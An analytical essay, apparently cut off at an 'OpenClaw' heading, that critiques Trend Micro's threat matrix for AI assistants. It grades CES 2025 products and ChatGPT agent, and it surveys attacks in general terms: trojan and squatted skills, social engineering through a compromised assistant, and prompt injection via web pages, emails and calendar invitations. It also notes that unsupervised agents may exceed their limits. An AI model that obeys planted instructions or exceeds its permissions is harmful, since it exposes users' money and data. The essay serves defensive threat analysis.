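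Suppose a smartwatch assistant reads its wearer's pulse and converts speech to text but cannot process images. If the analyst records level 5B, readers of the profile will assume that the assistant also handles images (level 3) and may waste time on attacks hidden in pictures. If the analyst records level 2, the profile will omit the pulse data. A list of inputs, each marked yes or no, would avoid both errors.

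Level 2 of ecosystem integration combines two abilities, chaining several sources and offering an API, but an assistant can have one without the other. The two abilities expose the assistant to different attacks, so a defender cannot tell from the level alone which attacks to worry about.

### Overlapping scales

Task complexity and ecosystem integration are hard to distinguish. Ciancaglini and colleagues use almost the same task, finding hotels and then restaurants, to illustrate level 5 of task complexity and level 2 of ecosystem integration. They describe ecosystem integration as complementary to task complexity but covering only the ability to connect to a larger system.

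However, a program can score low on task complexity and high on ecosystem integration. For example, a program that only explains and summarises might have access to a mailbox, a calendar and a bank account. That access would make it very attractive to an attacker, but an analyst who had dropped ecosystem integration as redundant could overlook the program. The 2013 procedure forbids duplicate dimensions but allows related ones, so keeping both scales is defensible.

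The wording of level 2 is harder to defend. It requires the assistant to chain its sources "natively", without an external framework such as LangChain, a software kit for connecting language models to other services. Users normally can't see how the assistant makes its connections, and the method doesn't matter to an attacker who has planted an instruction in one of the sources.

The ten scales have 58 levels, counting the lettered ones separately, which gives about 35 million possible combinations. Many of these could not be built, because some of the scales are related. For example, an assistant that only answers questions (agency 0) cannot replace a phone's operating system (task complexity 6). An empty combination in the matrix is therefore weaker evidence of a future product than it was in the taxonomy of mobile applications.

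### Ranks and arithmetic

The levels are ranks. Level 4 is more advanced than level 2 on the same scale, but not twice as advanced, and the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. Adding or averaging levels therefore gives meaningless results.

Suppose assistant P has agency 4 and user knowledge 0, while assistant Q has agency 2 and user knowledge 3. P averages 2 and Q averages 2.5, so Q looks more advanced. If the top level of agency were numbered 6 instead of 4, P would average 3 and come out ahead of Q, even though neither the order of the levels nor the assistants had changed.

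Analysts can safely use thresholds, such as "this attack needs agency of at least 3 and user knowledge of at least 2", because renumbering the levels changes the figures in the rule but not which assistants meet it. Ciancaglini and colleagues mostly use the levels this way when they give each threat a range. However, they also colour each range orange if its upper end is 1 to 3 and red if it is 4 to 6. This treats a 4 as equally serious on every scale, although 4 is the highest level of ubiquity and only a middling level of planning.

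Numbered levels also make the matrix awkward to extend. Anyone can add an eleventh scale, but inserting a level in the middle of an existing scale changes every number above it and every threat range that uses those numbers. The appendix also mislabels the top level of ecosystem integration as C4.4 instead of C3.4, which would cause confusion if someone later added a scale C4.

### Permissions and safeguards

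None of the scales records what a user has allowed the assistant to do, or safeguards such as spending limits. If one person let an assistant read her calendar and another gave the same assistant full use of his bank account, its capability profile would be the same in both cases.

There is a good argument for leaving safeguards out of the scale. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards, lists sources of risk separately from measures against them. Safety engineers identify the risks before they choose the measures. If a scale combined the two, a powerful assistant with a good safeguard would get a low grade, and the grade would be wrong as soon as someone switched the safeguard off.

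The agency scale combines ability with permission, because levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the user must approve the assistant's plan. A developer who adds a confirmation button to a level 4 assistant may lower it to level 3, even though the software is as capable as before. Grading ability separately and listing permissions and safeguards beside the profile would be more consistent.

Gipiškis and colleagues say that some of their categories overlap and that they intend them as a search aid, not a taxonomy. Several faults of the matrix would matter less if its makers had presented it the same way. Overlapping categories make a checklist take a little extra time to read, but in a profile they can distort a comparison between products.

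### Should the user's trust count?

The "required mental shift" scale, which grades the user's trust, is the oddest of the ten. Ciancaglini and colleagues say in their main text that it is not a capability, but call it one in their appendix. Two people with the same assistant can be at different levels, so the level cannot be a property of the product. The order of the levels is also doubtful, because someone may let an assistant switch off the lights (level 3) but still check everything it tells her about her health, and so not have fully reached level 2.

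The argument for including user trust as a scale is that many attacks need the user's cooperation. A false message from an assistant achieves little if the user ignores it. An attacker benefits from the trust that users actually have, so the scale is more useful if it measures that. It could also be read as the amount of trust a product requires before people will adopt it, which would make it a property of the product. That reading adds little to the other scales, since an assistant that makes payments already requires a user who will let it make them.

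*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that actual trust does not rise reliably with capability. If it did, an analyst could infer it from the other scales and drop this one. In the paper's experiment, 270 Reddit users in the United States saw a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant's panel beside it. For about half of them, the panel contained only a summary. For the others, it also contained topic tags and a fact-check. About half of each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output. All the text was written in advance, so everyone in the same condition saw the same thing.

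Participants who saw three functions rated the assistant as more multifunctional, with a standardised effect of 0.40. The effect on how intelligent it seemed was much smaller, at 0.13, and was not statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests. Mao and colleagues measured trust in the assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence (whether it seemed to have the user's interests in mind). The extra functions had effects of 0.11, 0.09 and 0.04 on these, none statistically reliable. The explanation had no reliable effect on any of the ratings.

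People who thought the assistant was intelligent tended to trust it more, especially its ability (an association of 0.65). Because they gave all these ratings in the same survey, the association does not show that seeming intelligent causes trust. After the researchers controlled for perceived intelligence, people who found the assistant more humanlike also tended to find it more benevolent, but not more able or more honest.

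The experiment gives some support for recording trust separately, because participants noticed the additional functions but did not reliably trust the assistant more. However, participants looked at the panel only once, and none of its functions acted on their behalf, so the results are weak evidence about people who have let an assistant manage their money for months. Small effects on trust are also still possible.

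Another weakness of the scale is that it puts all three kinds of trust in a single ranking. A user who lets an assistant book her travel is probably relying mostly on its ability, while one who gives it her card number because it reports a problem with a purchase is relying on its honesty. An analyst could better estimate how well the card-number fraud would work by asking users whether they think the assistant is honest than by looking up a level from 1 to 5.

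## How does an analyst get from a product to a list of threats?

An analyst starts by grading the product on all ten scales to produce its capability profile. Ciancaglini and colleagues described nine threats and gave each a threat range, the span of levels within which it applies. The analyst keeps the threats whose ranges fit the profile. Almost all the judgement goes into setting the grades and ranges, and a mistake in either causes errors in the list. TrendAI applied the method to three products from the CES 2025 show and published a reason for each grade, so readers can check the work.

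### Grading the products

Alexa, released in 2014 with Amazon's first Echo speaker, is easy to grade because it does so little. Trend Micro's *AIアシスタントのサイバーリスク分析* (2025), an introduction to the matrix for Japanese readers, puts Alexa and Siri at up to level 2 for agency, since they can run a routine on one command, and at level 1 for conversation. Ciancaglini and colleagues say the two assistants have practically no reasoning ability. This generation rises above the baseline only on ubiquity, where Siri is at level 2 because users carry it on their phones, while an Echo speaker is at level 1 because it stays in one place.

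ChatGPT with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI released in 2024, did much better on the interaction scales. It could hold a natural conversation (level 3), handle pictures as well as text, and keep track of what the user had said earlier. It had gained less in agency and reasoning. Ciancaglini and colleagues judged that assistants of this generation could fetch information from several sources but could not carry out a full travel plan with several companies, though they thought that was not far off. In *The Silent Leap*, TrendAI put this older ChatGPT at level 2 for planning and at level 1 for both user knowledge and ecosystem integration. Assistants had therefore become much better at conversation while still holding little that a thief would want.

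An analyst can grade an assistant from a description alone. Ciancaglini and colleagues graded Google's Astra by taking its release video at face value. They also graded EDITH, a fictional Marvel assistant that a superhero controls through sunglasses. EDITH commands a fleet of armed drones, but Trend Micro put it at level 3 for agency in the Japanese article, below the top level, because it asks its user before it attacks. Being able to grade assistants that do not exist yet is useful for forecasting, but a grade can be no more accurate than the publicity or film it is based on.

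TrendAI graded the CES products from public descriptions too, without testing them. Bee is the wearable that listens continuously, Umi is a wellness coach from Panasonic, and Delta Concierge is the airline's travel assistant. Outsiders could hardly have tested Umi or Delta Concierge. Panasonic (2025) said at the show that Umi would reach American customers later that year, and Delta had not yet built the concierge into its app.

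The scale codes below are the original ones from December 2024. Where TrendAI hesitated between two levels, the table gives both.

| Scale | Bee | Umi | Delta Concierge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Agency | 0 or 1 | 0, possibly 1 | 0, possibly 1 |
| A2 Task complexity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A3 Required mental shift | 2 or 3 | 2, possibly 3 | 2, possibly 3 |
| B1 Conversational complexity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 Input multimodality | 2 (speech converted to text) | 1 (text only) | 2 (speech converted to text) |
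| B3 Output multimodality | 1A (text) | 2 (multimedia) | 1A (text) |
| B4 Ubiquity | 2 as an app, 3 as a watch or tag | 2 | 2 |
| C1 Planning and logical reasoning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C2 User knowledge | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C3 Ecosystem integration | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Some of these grades rest on very little evidence. Bee's possible 1 for agency comes from a news article that says users can tell it to find a dinner spot that suits their tastes. The same example is also part of the case for its 2 in ecosystem integration. The agency grades for Umi and Delta Concierge depend on what "take actions on the user's behalf" means, which TrendAI could not determine. Delta Concierge's planning grade has firmer support, because the assistant can notice that a traveller's visa is about to expire and warn her, which takes about one step of inference.

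The three profiles are nearly the same. Umi and Delta Concierge differ on only two scales, input and output. Both are at level 2 for user knowledge, because that scale measures how an assistant learns about its user, regardless of what it learns. But Umi collects heart rates and sleep patterns, while Delta Concierge handles itineraries and payment details, and a criminal would use these quite differently.

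### The nine threats

Ciancaglini and colleagues compiled their list of threats by thinking about assistants as a criminal would. They describe the list as non-exhaustive. It was a forecast, so separate evidence is needed to show whether the attacks have happened.

| Threat | What the attacker does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Skill squatting | Publishes a malicious skill whose name sounds like a legitimate one, such as "Howtel" for "Hotel", so that a slip of the tongue opens the wrong skill | An assistant that opens skills by name |
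| Trojan skill | Publishes a skill that looks useful but secretly steals passwords, records conversations or runs commands | Users who install skills because they trust the platform |
| Metaverse avatar phishing | Imitates the user's assistant with a lifelike avatar in a shared virtual world, and asks for passwords or financial details | A virtual world in which people expect to meet their assistant |
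| Digital assistant social engineering | Manipulates what the assistant tells its user, so that it passes on a false request in the name of a trusted brand | Any assistant, though the deception works better on a trusting user |
| Malvertising (malicious advertising) | Corrupts what the assistant knows about the user's social circle, so that its recommendations lead her to harmful content | Community-level knowledge of the user |
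| Spear phishing (fraud tailored to one victim) | Has a compromised assistant use what it knows about the user to invent a plausible problem and ask for financial data | Some agency, but no authority to make payments |
| Semantic search abuse | Writes pages that match the meaning of a likely query, so that the assistant offers the user a harmful link as the answer | An assistant that searches the web by meaning, not by keyword |
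| Agents abuse | Feeds false data into the APIs the assistant consults, so that it recommends counterfeit goods or a scam | An assistant that relies on outside APIs for its decisions |
| Malicious external assistants | Sets up a hostile assistant, or takes over a trusted one's web address, to exploit the user's assistant and the data it may share | Contact with other assistants |

"Agents abuse" is a misleading name, since the attacker targets the APIs that supply the assistant with information, not the assistant itself. It is also hard to separate from semantic search abuse, because in both the attacker plants false information and waits for the assistant to repeat it. They differ in the channel that carries the false information, which affects how to defend against it. The operator of an assistant can filter search results, but has to check the data from a hotel's API in some other way,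 such as by comparing its prices with another supplier's.

Other entries also overlap. A skill called "Howtel" will normally do something harmful once it opens, so it is probably a trojan skill too. Spear phishing, as Ciancaglini and colleagues describe it, is social engineering through the assistant that uses the victim's own purchases as bait. This overlap is harmless when an analyst uses the list as a reminder, but it would be a mistake to count entries to decide which of two products is more dangerous, because one weakness can add two threats to the total.

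### Comparing a profile with the ranges

Ciancaglini and colleagues give each threat a range on the scales and say that this range shows where the threat exists. They do not spell out how to combine the scales, but their comparison with a bill of materials implies that a threat applies when *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *b* on every scale that matters to it, where *x* is the product's level and *a* and *b* are the ends of the threat's range on that scale. If the product falls outside the range on even one of these scales, the threat does not apply, just as a factory cannot assemble a machine when one part is missing.

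They discuss two of the ranges for malicious external assistants in their text. The task complexity range is 1 to 6, the whole scale, so it excludes no assistant. The level affects only the form the harm takes. At level 1 a hostile assistant can spread disinformation, and from level 2 up someone acts on what it says. For ecosystem integration, they take level 3 to mean that the user installed the other assistant herself, and anything higher to mean that her assistant installed it. That implies a range of 3 to 4. The older ChatGPT had task complexity 2, which is in range, and ecosystem integration 1, which is too low, so the threat does not apply to it.

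Spear phishing makes a better worked example because it has an upper limit. The ranges in the next table are illustrative and translate the written description of the threat into levels. "Some level of agency" becomes a minimum of 1. The invented problem has to sound plausible, so the assistant must know something about the user's habits (at least level 2 for user knowledge). For required mental shift, the user must be willing to do as the assistant says without checking (level 2) but must not yet have let it handle money (level 4).

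| Scale | Illustrative range | Bee, lower reading | Bee, higher reading | A travel assistant that can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Agency | 1 to 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A3 Required mental shift | 2 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C2 User knowledge | 2 to 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Does spear phishing apply? | | No, agency is too low | Yes | No, it already has authority to pay |

The upper limit exists because of what the attacker wants. Suppose he controls an assistant that knows its user bought a suitcase last week but cannot pay for anything. He can get her money only through her, so he has the assistant claim there is a problem with the suitcase and ask for her card number. Once she connects a card and lets the assistant pay, he no longer needs to deceive her and can have the assistant book a room at a hotel he owns.

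Connecting a card therefore removes spear phishing from the list just when the user's money is most exposed. Nothing on the list of nine fully replaces it, though a trojan skill that runs unauthorised commands comes close. The list is shorter but the product is no safer, so the length of a threat list is not a reliable measure of safety.

The upper limit is also too sharp. If an assistant is allowed to spend only 150 euros a month, an attacker who wants more still has a reason to ask for the user's bank password. Or the payment service may hide the card number from the assistant, and a thief who wants the number then has to get it from the user. It would be more cautious to treat the limit as the point where tricking the user becomes less necessary, and to keep the threat on the list with a note.

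Skill squatting has an upper limit for a different reason: the attack stops working on assistants with better conversational ability. Trend Micro's Japanese article describes Alexa and Siri, at conversation level 1, as vulnerable, and treats the threat to ChatGPT and Copilot, at level 3, as of little concern. An assistant that matches a spoken name to a list of skills can easily pick the wrong one, whereas one that follows the context is more likely to work out what the user wants. An analyst can therefore cross the threat off for a level 3 assistant with some confidence, provided the assistant really does use the context when it chooses a skill.

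The rule only determines whether a threat applies, so it cannot show that social engineering becomes more likely and more damaging as users trust their assistants with more. It lists the threat identically for a kitchen speaker and for an assistant with access to a savings account.

The analyst also has to decide how to handle an uncertain grade. Bee's agency is 0 or 1, and the table shows that whether spear phishing applies depends on which grade is used. For security work, it seems best to keep any threat that applies under at least one plausible grade and to record which grade it depends on. TrendAI does not say that it reasoned this way, but it may have, since it assigns spear phishing to all three CES products even though each has 0 as its main or lower grade for agency.

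### Checking TrendAI's lists

TrendAI assigned all nine threats to Bee and Delta Concierge, and seven to Umi, leaving out metaverse avatar phishing and malvertising. Assigning 25 of the 27 possible product-threat pairs gives a manufacturer little help in deciding where to spend money first. Several of the 25 also conflict with the descriptions of the threats or with TrendAI's own grades.

Malvertising is the clearest case. According to Ciancaglini and colleagues, its success depends on a deep understanding of "community-level user interactions", which corresponds to level 3 for user knowledge. Bee and Delta Concierge are only at level 2. TrendAI considered level 3 for both and rejected it, in Delta Concierge's case because the assistant does not track interactions beyond individual profiles. An attacker cannot corrupt information about a user's friends that the assistant does not have. Treating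 uncertain grades generously does not change the result, because TrendAI gave no alternative grade for user knowledge.

The threat of malicious external assistants raises the same difficulty. If it applies only from level 3 of ecosystem integration, it should not apply to any of the three products, since Bee is at level 2 and the others are at level 1. Yet all three lists include it.

Skill squatting is also doubtful. All three products score 0 for conversation, below the level at which Trend Micro's Japanese article places the concern, and Umi supposedly takes only typed text, so users can't mispronounce a skill's name. A typing error might have the same effect, since Ciancaglini and colleagues also mention users who slightly alter a skill's name. But the attacker needs somewhere to publish his skill. Delta Concierge connects to partners such as Uber, and Delta presumably chooses its partners.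 Level 1 of ecosystem integration is called "skill-based" whether the skills come from an open store or from a few companies under contract, but skill squatting is a serious prospect only with an open store.

#### Why does Umi have a shorter list?

TrendAI attributes the threat lists for Umi and Delta Concierge to the products' user knowledge, which it rates at level 2 for both. That shared rating cannot explain why one list has seven threats and the other nine. Under the rule, the difference must come from input or output, the only scales on which the two profiles differ.

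Output is an unlikely explanation, because the range for avatar phishing would have to include an assistant that produces text and exclude one that produces multimedia, even though an avatar is much closer to multimedia. Input is a more promising explanation for avatar phishing, because people would probably speak to an avatar and Umi's input grade is text only. But input doesn't explain malvertising, because a corrupted recommendation does as much harm to a user who types her question as to one who asks it aloud.

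The two products differ in their output and input grades, and both differences are questionable. TrendAI gave Umi level 2 for output because it provides "textual and graphic responses only", but gave Delta Concierge level 1A for nearly the same reason, that it mainly produces "text and graphic-based responses". Digital Trends' *Anthropic’s Claude and Panasonic team up to improve family time* (2025) reports that users set their goals in Umi through a natural-language voice interface. If that is right, Umi should have at least level 2 for input, like Delta Concierge.

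With those two corrections, Umi and Delta Concierge have the same profile on all ten scales, so the rule must give both products the same list of threats, whatever the ranges are.

Umi's grade for user knowledge may also be too low. Digital Trends describes an app that helps family members coordinate, set common goals and manage shared tasks, and Panasonic mentions a shared dashboard that displays progress and upcoming activities. To do this, an assistant would probably need to keep information about the people around each user, which is what level 3 requires. TrendAI did not give Umi that level because it judged that Umi does not track interactions with other users extensively. Going by the published descriptions, though, Umi fits community-level knowledge best of the three assistants, and it is the only one that TrendAI left off the list for malvertising.

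The 0 for conversation also looks low. Panasonic announced that Umi would use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and praised the model's ability to converse naturally. This is weaker evidence than the voice interface, because a developer can put a fluent model behind a set of fixed forms. But an analyst who had read the announcement would at least have wanted to know whether Umi did that.

#### Can an assistant act if it only provides information?

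All three products have 0 as a possible grade for agency, meaning that they only provide information, and 3 for task complexity, a level named "autonomous actions". Umi's main agency grade is 0. These agency and task complexity grades seem to contradict each other.

On one reading, they do not. Ciancaglini and colleagues' example of level 3 task complexity is checking which hotels have rooms. The assistant contacts a booking service, but the user gets only information. The Japanese edition of the CES article, Trend Micro's *「CES 2025」で発表されたAIデジタルアシスタントとそのセキュリティリスクの包括的な分析* (2025), translates the level's name as something like "basic operation", which fits a simple query much better than "autonomous actions" does.

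TrendAI's stated reason for Umi's task complexity grade rules out this reading, or nearly does. It gave Umi level 3 because the assistant "can take specific actions based on pre-defined inputs". An assistant that performs a set action on a set input is responding to single commands, which is level 1 for agency. Umi's agency should therefore be at least 1, unless it can't do this, in which case its task complexity should be lower than 3.

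The grades for the older ChatGPT have the opposite problem. In *The Silent Leap*, TrendAI gave it level 2 for agency (several actions from one command) and level 2 for task complexity (explaining without acting). By then autonomy had its own scale, so the agency grades are not strictly comparable with those from CES. Even so, a rater who read both articles would find a wellness app graded above ChatGPT in task complexity and below it in agency, and would have trouble saying what either scale measures.

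Whether spear phishing applies depends on agency. What counts as an action is unresolved, so the list of threats can change depending on the definition an analyst uses.

#### Risks outside the nine

The CES article is most useful where it identifies threats without using the ranges. For Umi, TrendAI considers fraudsters who pose as healthcare providers, and warns that one weak connection to an outside health device could let an attacker into the whole system. It also cites the breach at MyFitnessPal, a fitness app, which exposed the data of millions of users. For Delta Concierge, it considers someone who takes over an account and changes the traveller's plans or books trips at her expense, and a government that uses her itinerary to track her.

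TrendAI's researchers reached these threats by asking what data each product holds and who would want it. The two profiles alone would not have been enough, because both products have the same grade for user knowledge. The list of nine also has no entry for plain account theft, which TrendAI considers the most likely way to get at Bee's recordings, so an analyst who used only that list would have warned Bee's maker about fake avatars but not about passwords.

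### Making the grades repeatable

Four of the matrix's five creators wrote the CES article, yet they gave two products different grades for the same kind of output. Other people will probably be less consistent. The four worked from thin descriptions, and better evidence would have prevented some of their errors, but avoiding the rest would require a more careful procedure.

The obvious improvement is to run a fixed set of tasks on the product itself. This would settle many of the grades in an afternoon, at least for products already on sale. The tasks below are suggested for the four scales that matter most for security.

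| Scale | Task | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Tell the assistant "I have to be in Lisbon on Friday" without asking for anything | If it proposes a plan and waits for approval, it is at level 3. If it books the trip unasked, it is at level 4 |
| Task complexity | Ask it to book a refundable room | At level 2 it explains how. At level 3 it checks which hotels have rooms. At level 4 it completes the booking and can change it later |
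| User knowledge | Mention that a friend is allergic to nuts, and a week later ask where to take that friend to dinner | If it avoids nuts without a reminder, it keeps information about the user's circle, which is level 3 |
| Ecosystem integration | Ask for something that requires a service nobody has connected | If it finds the service and starts using it, it is at level 4 |

The allergy test would have been worth running on Bee, because TrendAI only assumed that the device does not keep what it picks up about other people. A tester could wear the device during a conversation with a colleague who has agreed to take part, then ask it some days later what the colleague said about herself. A correct answer would show that Bee had kept the information, though a failure to answer would not quite prove that it had stored nothing.

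An analyst cannot settle the grade for required mental shift by testing the product, because the grade describes the user. The analyst would have to find out how many users connect a card and how many check what the assistant tells them.

Testers should record the evidence for each grade, along with the product version, the date and the settings. A company can add payments to an assistant overnight, and last month's profile is then wrong about the capability that matters most. Testers should also record which permissions they granted, since an assistant without calendar access may look less capable than it is.

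When an analyst has no evidence about an ability, the right entry is "unknown". TrendAI gave Umi and Delta Concierge 0 for agency, citing limited information, but limited information doesn't show that an ability is missing. Under the rule, a 0 can remove a threat from the list, while "unknown" would keep it there until somebody found out whether the product has the ability.

Two people should then grade each product without seeing each other's grades. The four researchers published one agreed set of grades, so a reader cannot tell whether they argued over Umi's output or never compared it with Delta Concierge's. Separate grades would have exposed the problem before publication. They would also show which scales graders disagree on most, and therefore which ones need their wording revised.

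Raters also need a measure of how well they agree, and a simple percentage can overstate their agreement. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 20 assistants has agency 0 or 1. They both choose 0 for 14 assistants and 1 for two, and they disagree about the other four, with each rater choosing 1 for two of them. They agree in 80% of cases. But each rater chose 0 for 16 of the 20, so two people grading at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for correcting this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these raters did rather poorly. Correcting for chance is especially important with grades like those from CES, where the three products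 have the same level on many scales.

For scales with several levels, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 4 as worse than one between 0 and 1. The levels are only ranks, so the scale doesn't determine how much worse. The raters should therefore agree on the weights before they start and publish them.

The raters should compare their threat lists as well as their grades, since the grades matter only for the threats they lead to. Two raters could disagree about whether Bee is a mobile or a wearable device and still list the same threats, but if they differ by one level on its agency, one may list spear phishing and the other may not. A kappa for each threat would show which parts of the result a manufacturer could rely on.

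Raters could agree closely and still be wrong. If two raters both worked from a description of Umi that left out its voice interface, both would enter "text only", and the error would not lower their kappa for that scale.

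## How did the matrix change when assistants began to act on their own?

The CES graders had more trouble with agency than with any other scale, and it is the only one that Trend Micro's researchers have reported rewriting. By August 2025, they had split it into separate scales for agency and autonomy. They used the new version to grade ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that could carry out long tasks on a virtual computer.

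### What was wrong with the first agency scale

Levels 0 to 2 of the original scale measure how much the assistant does on one command: nothing, one action or several. At level 3, the assistant also suggests a goal but needs the user's confirmation, which level 4 removes. The upper levels therefore mix two things: whether the assistant chooses what to do and whether anyone supervises it as it acts.

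An assistant can work unsupervised (level 4) without being able to suggest goals (level 3), and the reverse is also possible. For example, a traveller might tell her assistant to book the cheapest refundable room in Lisbon and go to bed. The assistant compares sites, books a room and pays without asking her anything. It is at level 4 because it works unsupervised, even though it suggested no goal. Another traveller's assistant notices a meeting in Lisbon in his calendar, decides that he needs a hotel, picks one and waits for him to agree. This assistant is at level 3, although it made more of the decisions.

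The two assistants also need different protection. The first will pay a fraudulent hotel before anyone checks the booking, so it needs a spending limit or a confirmation step. The second already has a confirmation step, but someone can prompt it to plan a trip by sending its user a false calendar invitation.

### Agency and autonomy

Gariuolo and Ciancaglini separated the two abilities in June 2025, in the first of two articles called *The Road to Agentic AI*. To decide which products should be called "agentic", they compared 13 descriptions by researchers, technology companies and journalists. All 13 included the pursuit of goals. They concluded that this requires both agency (the ability to make independent decisions in pursuit of a goal) and autonomy (the ability to execute those decisions without human input). In a system with several agents, the orchestrator provides the agency and the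 agents under it provide the autonomy.

Their example of agency without autonomy is an assistant such as GPT-4 or Gemini drafting an email. It decides how best to write the message but does nothing until the user asks. They call such assistants reactive.

They also attach different risks to the two halves. An attacker who exploits a weakness in the orchestrator can change the goal, and the agents will then pursue the wrong one. An unsupervised system may also exceed its limits without any attacker. They argue that forbidding it to make payments or read certain files does not fully solve this, because an attacker may be able to compromise those restrictions too.

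TrendAI then divided autonomy into three levels. At level 0 the assistant acts only on the user's requests. At level 1 it works under supervision and needs explicit confirmation. At level 2 it manages tasks independently, without oversight.

This scale also mixes two tests, who starts a task (level 0) and who approves the actions (levels 1 and 2). The table applies both to three assistants. TrendAI graded ChatGPT agent and OpenClaw, while Alexa's 0 follows from the definition of that level.

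| Assistant | Who starts the task? | Who approves the actions? | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, running a "good night" routine | The user | Nobody | 0 |
| ChatGPT agent | The user | The user, for important actions | 1 |
| OpenClaw | The user, by setting an objective | Nobody, unless the user arranges it | 2 |

In all three cases the user starts the task, so the difference between level 0 and level 2 probably comes from the task's length and difficulty, which other scales already cover. Alexa also asks for less confirmation than ChatGPT agent, despite its lower level. For example, playing a recording of "good night" near an Echo speaker turns the lights off at once.

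A low level therefore offers little protection. Gariuolo and Ciancaglini describe Gemini as reactive, but Nassi and colleagues still used a calendar invitation to make it open a window. Acting only on requests hardly protects an assistant if an attacker can write something it mistakes for a request. Two entries, one for whether the assistant can start a task and one for whether a person approves its actions, would describe these products better than a single level.

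TrendAI's wording has also changed. *The Silent Leap* defines autonomy as the ability to *execute* decisions without human input, as the June article does. But TrendAI's labels for the ChatGPT comparison describe autonomy as the ability to *make* decisions without human input, and agency as the ability to perform actions on the user's behalf. This is nearly the reverse of the June definitions, so two graders relying on different passages could reasonably disagree.

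The agency scale has also become somewhat less useful. ChatGPT agent and earlier ChatGPT both get level 2, for chaining several actions from one command. Alexa reached the same level in 2024 with its routines. But a routine's steps are fixed in advance, whereas ChatGPT agent works out its own, and the June definition of agency is about making that kind of decision. The planning scale still separates the two, with Alexa near the bottom and ChatGPT agent near the top. TrendAI does not explain what became of levels 3 and 4 of the old agency scale.

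### Comparing old grades with new ones

The renumbering of task complexity and required mental shift can cause serious misreadings. ChatGPT agent has the code A3.5, which now means it can replace several apps. In the December 2024 table, A3.5 meant that users let the assistant take actions for which they are legally liable. Including the version date with every published code would help.

Old grades for task complexity and required mental shift remain valid once someone has changed the code. An old agency grade of 0, 1 or 2 usually becomes the same agency level with autonomy 0, because at those levels the assistant responds to commands. An old agency grade of 3 implies autonomy 1 and a 4 implies autonomy 2, but neither is enough to determine the new agency level.

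Even the lower agency grades do not always convert to autonomy grades. TrendAI gave the airline assistant Delta Concierge 0 or possibly 1 for agency at CES, which would make it reactive. But it presumably gives visa warnings without being asked, which fits autonomy 0 only if a warning does not count as an action.

The threat ranges have not been updated to match the scales. Ciancaglini and colleagues set them in 2024 for the original ten, and neither *The Silent Leap* nor the OpenClaw analysis supplies new ones that include autonomy. In both articles, Trend Micro's researchers instead describe the risk of each capability separately. This is easier to follow and avoids some of the odd results the ranges produced for the CES products, but readers can no longer check a threat list against a published rule. An analyst who wants to use the nine threats today has to grade agency on the old scale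 or invent a range for autonomy.

### From ChatGPT to ChatGPT agent

TrendAI compared ChatGPT agent with earlier versions of ChatGPT on 1 August 2025. The agent scored higher on five of the eleven scales.

| Scale | Earlier ChatGPT | ChatGPT agent | Risk that TrendAI attaches to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 Autonomy | 0 | 1 | An attacker can steer its actions without the user noticing at once |
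| A3 Task complexity | 2 | 5 | Some of its mistakes are irreversible |
| C1 Planning and logical reasoning | 2 | 5 | Text hidden in a web page or its metadata can influence its decisions, and its behaviour in unfamiliar situations is harder to predict |
| C2 User knowledge | 1 | 2 | Someone who compromises it can learn the user's habits and preferences |
| C3 Ecosystem integration | 1 | 2 | A breach can expose connected accounts and websites where the user is logged in |

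The two assistants had the same levels on the other six scales: 2 for agency, 3 for required mental shift, 3 for conversation, 4 for input, 2 for output and 2 for ubiquity.

TrendAI emphasises that small advances can greatly change the risks. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to compare how far each capability rose. Planning rose by three levels, but independent tests give little support to the claim that better planning makes an assistant more vulnerable to prompt injection. Ecosystem integration rose by only one level, but that let the agent combine a user's calendar and email in a single task, so an attacker who got an instruction into an email could hope to reach the calendar as well.

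OpenAI made the agent ask for confirmation before a purchase, required the user to supervise it while it sent an email, and blocked bank transfers. TrendAI says the agent could technically operate unsupervised. If autonomy is an ability, the agent should therefore have been at level 2. TrendAI's rating of 1 reflects OpenAI's safeguards, so the new scale still combines ability with permission, as the old agency scale did.

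#### Was earlier ChatGPT really so limited?

TrendAI put earlier ChatGPT at level 1 for user knowledge because it held "only static information such as language preference and location". That description was already out of date when TrendAI published its comparison. More than three months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory so that it could draw on past chats as well as its list of saved memories, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. A background process called "dreaming" selected what to remember, so users no longer had to save every detail themselves. An assistant that learns about its user from conversations over time fits level 2.

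The agent's own level 2 is also doubtful. Trend Micro later reported that the agent typically kept its context for only one session. If so, ordinary ChatGPT may have remembered more about its users, and the agent's level could even be lower than ChatGPT's, although the table shows it as higher.

The correction would also change the threat list. In the illustrative range given earlier, spear phishing requires a user knowledge level of at least 2. Earlier ChatGPT meets the other conditions, with agency 2 and required mental shift 3, so the threat applies if its user knowledge is graded 2 but not if it is graded 1. An analyst who relied on TrendAI's grade would have treated fraud based on the victim's habits as a new danger of ChatGPT agent, when users of earlier ChatGPT already faced it.

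Some of the other grades for earlier ChatGPT look low too. TrendAI describes the agent as combining earlier specialised tools, including ones for web interaction and deep research. Users who had those tools already had an assistant that did more than write instructions, so the jump in task complexity from 2 to 5 probably overstates what changed that summer. The grade of 3 for required mental shift is odd because it means that users let earlier ChatGPT carry out basic actions, when a grade of 2 for task complexity means that it couldn't carry out any.

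Nobody can now test the agent to settle these doubts. The product is no longer available, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, which recommends ChatGPT Work for long tasks.

### OpenClaw

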